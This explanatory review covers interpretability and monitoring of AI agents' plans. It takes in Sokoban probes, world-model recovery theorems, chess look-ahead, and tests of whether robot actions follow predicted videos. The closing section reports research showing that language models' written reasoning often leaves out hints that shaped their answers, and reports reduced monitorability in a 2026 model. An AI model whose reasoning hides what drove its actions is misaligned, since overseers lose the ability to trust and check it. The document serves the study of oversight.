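With 50,000 recorded steps as training data, access to the plan raised the predictor's accuracy on MuZero's next five actions from 40 to 87 per cent. If the errors at each step were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83 to 97 per cent. The plan could have been much less informative, because MuZero searches again before every move and may choose a different action from the one it planned. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. For the DRC and IMPALA, activations moderately improved predictions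 of actions but not of visits to the blue square.

The experiment gave the explicit planners an advantage on that second task. MuZero normally plans in hidden states that need not resemble the board, but Chung and colleagues gave it Thinker's type of world model, with an extra loss for reproducing the whole board. Its plan therefore included pictures in which the blue square could appear. The result supports planning with a readable forecast more than it supports MuZero as originally designed.

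The reader was also a neural network, which learned from tens of thousands of examples how each agent's plan related to its actions. A person could probably follow one short sequence of predicted boards, but the experiment doesn't show how well people would predict the agent's behaviour or notice a dangerous plan.

A plan can be present in the DRC's activations without being easy to use, so the modest result for the DRC doesn't necessarily contradict the probes' high scores. A probe can miss a few arrows and still get a high F1 score, whereas one wrong action counted as a complete failure in Chung and colleagues' test. Their predictor also had to find the useful information itself, while the probes worked on concepts that Bush and colleagues had chosen because they suited Sokoban.

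### Simulating the policy

For an agent without a planner, an inspector can also build a world model and run the policy inside it. Chung and colleagues trained one model for the DRC and another for IMPALA. The agents never used these models to choose their moves. The researchers simulated each agent for five steps and gave the result to the predictor, which did better than the predictors given MuZero's and Thinker's plans. It also predicted visits to the blue square very well.

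This worked because the models were nearly perfect. Chung and colleagues then repeated the comparison in three harder settings. In the first, they made the world model much smaller. In the second, they randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing. In the third, they displayed the agent up to one square from its true position. The small model sometimes predicted that a box would be pushed through a wall, and the blue square disappeared from its predictions.

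Predictors that read explicit plans generally lost less accuracy at predicting actions. A planner may still follow a plan based on a faulty forecast, so the plan remains a good guide to its actions. A simulated policy can encounter boards unlike any in its training, where its moves may differ from those it would make in the real game. Neither approach was consistently better at predicting visits to the blue square. Each of these settings had only one trained agent of each type, so small differences mean little.

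Simulation also relies on the inspector's model to forecast what happens, so it doesn't reveal the policy's own forecast, which an inspector may want to know. In the example of the yielding driver, simulating the car could show that it will turn and how often the turns would go wrong, but not whether the car's own estimate was 5 failures in 1,000 turns or 50.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

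*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an inspector can recover a world model from a policy's choices alone, without seeing its activations. The policy must accept goals as inputs and be good at achieving many of them.

Suppose the agent repeatedly turns in front of an oncoming driver who yields with probability 0.95. The inspector offers it a choice of two goals for the next 20 turns: the driver yields at most k times, or more than k times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which goal it chose. When k is 18, the second goal is more likely to succeed, at 74 per cent. When k is 19, the first is more likely, at 64 per cent. If a good agent switches goals between k = 18 and k = 19, the inspector can infer that the driver yields about 19 times in 20.

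The theorem applies to goals made up of steps in sequence and choices between such sequences. A goal has depth n if its longest sequence has n steps. The agent's failure rate δ (delta) is defined by comparison with the best possible agent: for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of moving to a given state after a given action, and P̂ is the inspector's estimate, then

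|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. With a failure rate of 10 per cent and goals of depth 100, the error is at most 0.033 when P is 0.95 and 0.011 when P is 0.995, which is barely small enough for the inspector to tell the two probabilities apart. With a depth of 50, the errors could be too large to do so.

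The bound is less useful for rare events. If the driver fails to yield with probability 0.005 and the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.011, the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.016. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may not need to learn about some unlikely events at all. Those events may matter most for safety.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, the agent must see the full state, and every state must be reachable from every other. Sokoban breaks the last condition because boxes can get stuck, and driving breaks it if a crash can't be undone. The agent must choose its actions without randomness and have a known bound on its failure rate. It must also take goals such as having a driver yield at most 18 times, which few driving policies would take as input.

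Richens and colleagues ran an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The assumption about the failure rate may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

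They also prove that long goals are essential, because an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin between the two goals, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, choices between just two sequences are enough.

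Cifuentes's theorem covers environments that the agent can't fully see, but it defines goals in terms of the true state, which the agent may never observe. Oddly, the agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. In the vault example, an agent could become very good at producing camera images of a diamond without its choices revealing whether the diamond was there. He also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

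Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan. The recovered model also describes the real environment, but an inspector often wants to know what the agent wrongly believes. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant that recovers the agent's own world model, but it assumes that the agent has such a model and acts almost optimally according to it, which is close to what the inspector was trying to find out.

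### Chess and language models

Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a stronger network that nobody built for such experiments and that can suggest a move without searching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied it on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They used activation patching, replacing the activations for individual squares and measuring the effect on the network's output. Replacing those for squares that pieces would reach later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its next move. Disabling a single connection that carries information between such squares also had a large effect.

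Jenner and colleagues conclude that look-ahead matters in many tactically complex positions. They didn't work out the algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines of play, and they caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, though both abilities depend heavily on the position.

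A network may also look ahead correctly and then choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then lose, to determine whether the look-ahead fails or whether it works normally and learned preferences for certain moves override it. The paper's subtitle supports the second explanation. If so, an inspector who decoded only the look-ahead might expect a move that the network doesn't play.

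The best-known example in language models comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. It had apparently chosen a possible ending in advance and written the line to reach it.

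Their method finds features automatically and people interpret them afterwards, so nobody has to guess the right concepts at the start. But as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, such explanations hold only for the prompt that the researchers studied, whereas an analysis of the weights can apply to every input. The plan was also for the model's own words, which makes it closer to the action forecasts that CoPE trains than to a prediction of how another driver will behave.

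### Unknown concepts, larger worlds and ignored features

The right concepts were fairly easy to guess in Sokoban because the DRC's activations have the same layout as the board and the plan consists of simple facts about each square. A driving policy that works from camera images has no such tidy grid, and its plan might depend on a mixture of speed, distance and road markings that has no common name. If a probe for "the oncoming driver will yield" failed, an inspector couldn't tell whether the network lacked the information or stored it in a form the probe couldn't read.

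A successful probe could also hide a mistaken forecast. Suppose an internal number u acts as the car's estimate of the probability that the driver will yield, and u is 0.995 in situations where drivers yield 95 per cent of the time. A probe trained on recorded outcomes would learn to output 0.95 whenever u is 0.995. The inspector would see a calibrated forecast even though the car acted on an overconfident one. When forecasting and planning are separate, the inspector can read the number that the planner receives.

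The Sokoban probes are less likely to mislead in this way because their labels describe what the agent itself did, which matches its plan if it followed the plan. Labels for other road users describe what those people did, which the policy may have predicted wrongly.

It is also unclear how far the methods extend to larger environments. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. Simulating the policy instead is not easy, because it requires a world model that generates the same kind of input the policy receives. Chung and colleagues say this may be too difficult for camera images in real driving.

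No method can read a forecast that the network never makes. The blue square in Chung and colleagues' experiment had no effect on the reward, so training put little pressure on the DRC and IMPALA to track it. Similarly, if training never penalised a car for splashing people at a bus stop, its policy might not represent whether a puddle was deep enough to soak them. A probe for this would then find nothing, even though the puddle was clearly visible to the camera. Engineers can add a training loss that makes a model predict such details. The loss that Chung and colleagues added to their world models didn't make the planners play worse.

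## Whether the action depends on the future the model displays

A model trained to predict details such as the depth of a puddle can also display them, as world action models do in their videos. An inspector can then see a predicted future without training a probe, but the model may not have used the video to choose its action.

### Agreement, accuracy and dependence

Suppose a robot is about to pick up a mug, and a screen shows the model's predicted video of the gripper closing on the handle and lifting the mug. The video agrees with the action if the motor commands would move the arm as shown. It is accurate if the real grasp goes as shown. The action depends on the video if a different video would have led to different commands.

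A video can agree with the commands without being accurate or affecting them. Suppose the network computes both from the same internal features, and neither from the other. The arm moves to the mug's handle, as the video showed, but the mug is greasy and slips, which the video did not show. If an engineer had replaced the video with one of a grasp at the rim, the arm would still have gone to the handle.

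A video can also be accurate by luck. The video might show the gripper stopping level with the mug's handle, while the commands would lower it two centimetres further. If a safety limit in the arm's controller stops the gripper at the handle's height, the robot lifts the mug as shown, even though the commands didn't match the video or depend on it.

The action may depend on the video without matching it. Suppose a second network computes the robot's commands from the video, but a fault shifts every grasp three centimetres to the left. If the video shows the gripper grasping the handle, the real gripper misses it, so the video is inaccurate. The action still depends on the video, because a video of a grasp at the rim would have made the robot reach for the rim instead and miss it by the same distance.

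Someone who watches the video to decide whether to stop the robot mainly needs the video to be accurate, but redirecting the robot by editing the video works only if the action depends on it. Dependence also gives some reason to expect the video and the action to agree in unfamiliar situations, where they may disagree if the model only computes both from shared features.

### Comparing the future with what happens

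*Is the Future Compatible?* tests accuracy by comparing the predicted image with what the robot's camera records after it acts. The score is

c = exp(−0.1 × d),

where d is the mean squared difference between compressed versions of the two images. A perfect prediction scores 1. The paper tests Cosmos Policy on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. It also tests LingBot-VA, which generates the future first and infers the action from it, on about 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

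Successful attempts tended to have more accurate predicted futures. After adjustment for differences between tasks, successes scored higher on accuracy than failures by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen success would outscore a randomly chosen failure about 70 and 76 per cent of the time, respectively. The paper reports 77 and 88 per cent for a similar measure, but only on tasks where successes had the higher average score.

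This link doesn't show that accurate forecasts cause success. A robot that drops a mug ends up in a scene its training data rarely covered, so the failure itself may make later forecasts worse.

In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failures scored higher than successes because the robot had often stalled and the model correctly predicted an almost motionless scene. The paper calls this background collapse. In general, the more the scene changed, the lower the score tended to be (correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA), so ranking robots by this score alone would favour those that do very little.

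An accurate prediction can also show a mistake before it happens. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that correctly predicted a set of blocks would end up in the wrong order, then left them that way. A person watching the predictions could have stopped the robot, but a high accuracy score would not have revealed the mistake. In another failure, the predicted scene differed from the real one.

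A robot can't compare a forecast with the outcome before it acts, so *Is the Future Compatible?* also tests a way to choose actions without knowing the outcome. The model generates eight candidate actions, each with a predicted future, and the robot carries out the one whose future is closest to the average of the eight futures. Success rose from 66.6 to 67.3 per cent on the kitchen tasks, which is about eight more successes in 1,200 attempts and could easily be chance. On the two-armed tasks it rose from 90.2 to 93.0 per cent, or about 14 more successes in 500 attempts.

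The kitchen simulator also let the researchers try all eight actions from the same state and keep the one whose forecast proved most accurate, but even this raised success only to 68.0 per cent. A real robot would have to rely on the average, which can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. For example, if all eight futures show a firm grip on the greasy mug, choosing the most typical one won't stop the mug from slipping.

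### Comparing the future with the action

Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, check agreement before the robot moves. They train a separate inverse dynamics model on recordings of robots, apply it to the imagined video and compare the commands it infers with those the world action model issued. The agreement score is

½ × exp(−L) + ½ × g,

where L is the average difference between the two sets of arm commands, in standard deviations, and g is the share of time steps at which both sets have the gripper open or both have it closed. If the arm commands differ by half a standard deviation on average and the gripper commands match at 28 of 32 steps, the score is ½ × 0.61 + ½ × 0.875 = 0.74.

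Their selection method, WISE, adds two other scores. One measures whether the commands are smooth and within the robot's limits, and the other estimates progress towards the goal from the last imagined frame. The world action model generates four candidates, and the robot carries out the one with the highest total.

In 50 simulated attempts, the model Cosmos 3 Edge succeeded 3 times with a single candidate and 12 times with WISE. Choosing by agreement alone gave 8 successes, and choosing by progress alone gave 10. In 2,000 attempts at other simulated tasks, WISE raised DreamZero's success rate from 75.1 to 78.3 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for a selector that used only the progress estimate.

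Much of the gain may therefore come from the progress score. Leaving out the agreement score would have changed the chosen candidate in 17 per cent of decisions in the first test and 30 per cent in the second, but this doesn't show that the other choices would have been worse. Each attempt took about three and a half times as long with WISE.

Ahmed and colleagues stress that agreement concerns only the model's own output, which may not match the real environment. In one of their examples, the imagined banana stays near the gripper, while the robot knocks the real one away. Agreement could still be perfect in such a case, because the inverse dynamics model infers only the robot's movement. A high score also doesn't show that the commands depend on the video, since a network that computed both from shared features could score just as well.

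A low score is a more useful warning, because the video and the commands can't both be right about how the arm will move. However, the inverse dynamics model was trained on real recordings, so it may sometimes misread a generated video.

### Fast-WAM and the dispute over generating futures

A robot that performs just as well without generating a future may not need one to choose its actions. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a model, all built from the same video generator with an added action module. In the version called Fast-WAM, the action module can read only the current image and the instruction, even during video training. The table gives success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboTwin and LIBERO.

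| Version | Learns from video | Future generated at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | yes | none | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | yes | together with the action | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Inverse dynamics | yes | before the action | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | no | none | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Omitting the video training lowered Fast-WAM's success by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. Generating a future at run time changed success by at most 1.2 points, helping on LIBERO but not on RoboTwin. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce a block of actions, while the inverse dynamics version took 810. Yuan and colleagues suggest that video prediction may help mainly through what the model learns from it during training.

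The averages hide large differences between tasks. On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in about 94 per cent of attempts, compared with 51 per cent for the joint version and 54 per cent for the inverse dynamics version. The other two versions did better than Fast-WAM at moving a can to a pot, succeeding in about 98 per cent of attempts each, compared with 89 per cent.

Engineers could run Fast-WAM's video predictor alongside the robot and show people the result. Even if the video were accurate, changing the predicted frames could not change the action, because the action module can't read them.

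Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, remark that Fast-WAM and a similar model perform slightly worse than LingBot-VA, which generates the future first. This is weak evidence that generating a future helps, because the models differ in other ways. In Yuan and colleagues' figures, LingBot-VA scored 92.2 per cent on RoboTwin, only 0.4 points more than Fast-WAM, and it had extra training on robot data. Without that training, it scored 80.6 per cent in scenes with no random changes.

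Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) present much stronger evidence in *iWAM*. They trained a policy in the style of Fast-WAM and an inverse dynamics policy with the same video generator and action modules of the same size, then tested both on familiar tasks, altered versions of those tasks, and new tasks in new surroundings. The last column shows their own model.

| Test | Fast-WAM style | Inverse dynamics | iWAM |
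|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar simulated tasks (LIBERO) | 97.6% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| The same tasks with altered objects, positions or instructions | 51.3% | 54.4% | 54.0% |
| New simulated tasks | 9.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Generating a future made little difference on familiar tasks, which supports Yuan and colleagues, but it made a very large difference on new ones. Each model had only 120 simulated attempts and 60 real ones at the new tasks, but chance could hardly explain a gap this large. The Fast-WAM-style policy sometimes handled the wrong object or abandoned the right one after a missed grasp, even though the video generator could predict sensible futures for the same scenes. The planner in Sobal and colleagues' maze experiments also had its clearest advantage in unfamiliar layouts.

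Not every policy needs to generate a future. π0.5, a vision-language-action model that was trained differently and generates no video, succeeded in 65 per cent of its attempts at the new simulated tasks.

iWAM also chooses actions without generating a complete future. Its type of video generator turns each sample of starting noise into one particular future over many steps. During training, iWAM works backwards from a recorded future to the noise that would have produced it. It then begins a single large step forward from that noise, and the action module learns to infer the recorded action from the activations in that step. At run time, iWAM draws fresh noise and again uses the activations from one step, which takes about a sixth as long as the inverse dynamics method.

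Matching the noise to the recording was important on the large and varied dataset used for the new tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues drew the noise at random during training, the action module fitted the data poorly, even if the model generated the whole future first. For example, if a recording shows the robot reaching round the left of a vase, the model may generate a future from random noise in which the robot reaches round the right. The action module would then be trained to produce the recorded action from a future that doesn't match it.

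iWAM's actions therefore seem to depend on information about a future that nobody sees. An inspector could probably recover a picture of it by letting the model finish its one step. In a related test, an inverse dynamics policy that used futures generated in a single step succeeded in 92.5 per cent of the new simulated attempts, so such futures contain most of what the robot needs. They may still be too rough for a person to read.

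### Changing the future to see if the action changes

Comparing separately trained models can't establish whether a particular robot's actions depend on its generated future. A model trained without access to the future may learn to make better use of the current image instead. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) makes this objection and proposes changing the future inside a trained model while keeping everything else the same.

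The paper describes two interventions. One mixes noise into the model's internal representation of the future, at three strengths, while preserving the average and spread of its values. The other swaps the two parts of the predicted future, so the content is the same but the order is wrong. The researchers then measure how much the motor commands change and how often the robot still succeeds.

Noise can disrupt a network without revealing what information the network was using, as random weights sometimes did in the Sokoban experiments. Swapping the order is a more specific test, and substituting a different but equally plausible future would be stricter still. Suppose the video shows the robot gripping the mug at the handle, and an engineer replaces it with one in which the grip is ten centimetres to the left. If the commanded grip also moves ten centimetres, the action follows the video.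 The action doesn't depend on the video if the commanded grip stays where it was. A shift of four centimetres would suggest that the robot combines the video with its camera input.

Such a test would need to change only what a person can see in the video, because the internal representation may also contain details the video doesn't show. If the action depends on those details, someone watching the video could still misjudge what the robot will do.

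Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, disturbed different parts of the future imagined by a model similar to the joint version of Fast-WAM. They tested it on five tasks with a real robot, making 100 attempts at each, and recorded how often the robot completed each stage. When the robot was searching for an object or approaching it, disturbing the more distant future did the most harm. When it was grasping, placing or handing over an object, disturbing the next few moments did more harm. The robot therefore used its imagined future, but the part it relied on changed during the task.

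They also blocked all of the action module's access to the imagined future. A larger share of the failures then occurred before the robot touched anything, which suggests that the imagined future helps most at that stage. But this larger share doesn't show how many more attempts failed.

Zhu and colleagues then built ProWAM, which estimates how far a task has progressed and uses the estimate to adjust how strongly the action module attends to the predicted future. Average success on eight long tasks was 72 per cent, up from 56 per cent for Fast-WAM. In a separate comparison, adding the progress estimate without this adjustment gave 66 per cent, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the gain. Success was only 58 per cent when the action module attended to the predicted future at full strength throughout the task, which suggests that a robot can rely too much on its predictions.

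ProWAM's control learned partly from labels that assigned more use of the predicted future while the robot was moving towards an object and less during contact. Its following this pattern is therefore not independent evidence that the pattern is right. If the pattern is right, though, the video will tend to influence the action less during contact, when a mistake may do the most damage.

To test whether a model's actions depend on the future it displays, researchers need to change that future, not just the scene. In *Enfold* by Zeng, Xing and colleagues (2026), a person altered the scene in front of a robot, and both the predicted video and the robot's actions adapted. The examples suggest that the robot wasn't just replaying a learned movement. But Enfold's action module never uses the video generator, which runs only when someone requests a video. The video and the actions adapted together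 because the model computes both from the current scene. Features shared between video and action prediction could also partly explain why DreamZero's robot carried out the movements in its video even when those movements were wrong.

The predicted video may also fail to change when the scene does. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine models that generate video from a starting image, before and after a physical change to the scene. In some cases the two videos were nearly identical, although the change should have had a clear effect. If a robot's video predictions had this fault but its action module chose actions from the camera image, the robot might respond correctly to a change while its display still showed the old future.

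### Written reasoning as a displayed plan

Language agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and a reader can treat this text as a displayed plan. Researchers can test it in a similar way, by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answer depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. Reasoning can also leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team slipped hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. Both studies used models that are now old. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra,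 which means that a reader can learn less about the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. The reasoning may still affect what the model does, even if people find it hard to interpret.
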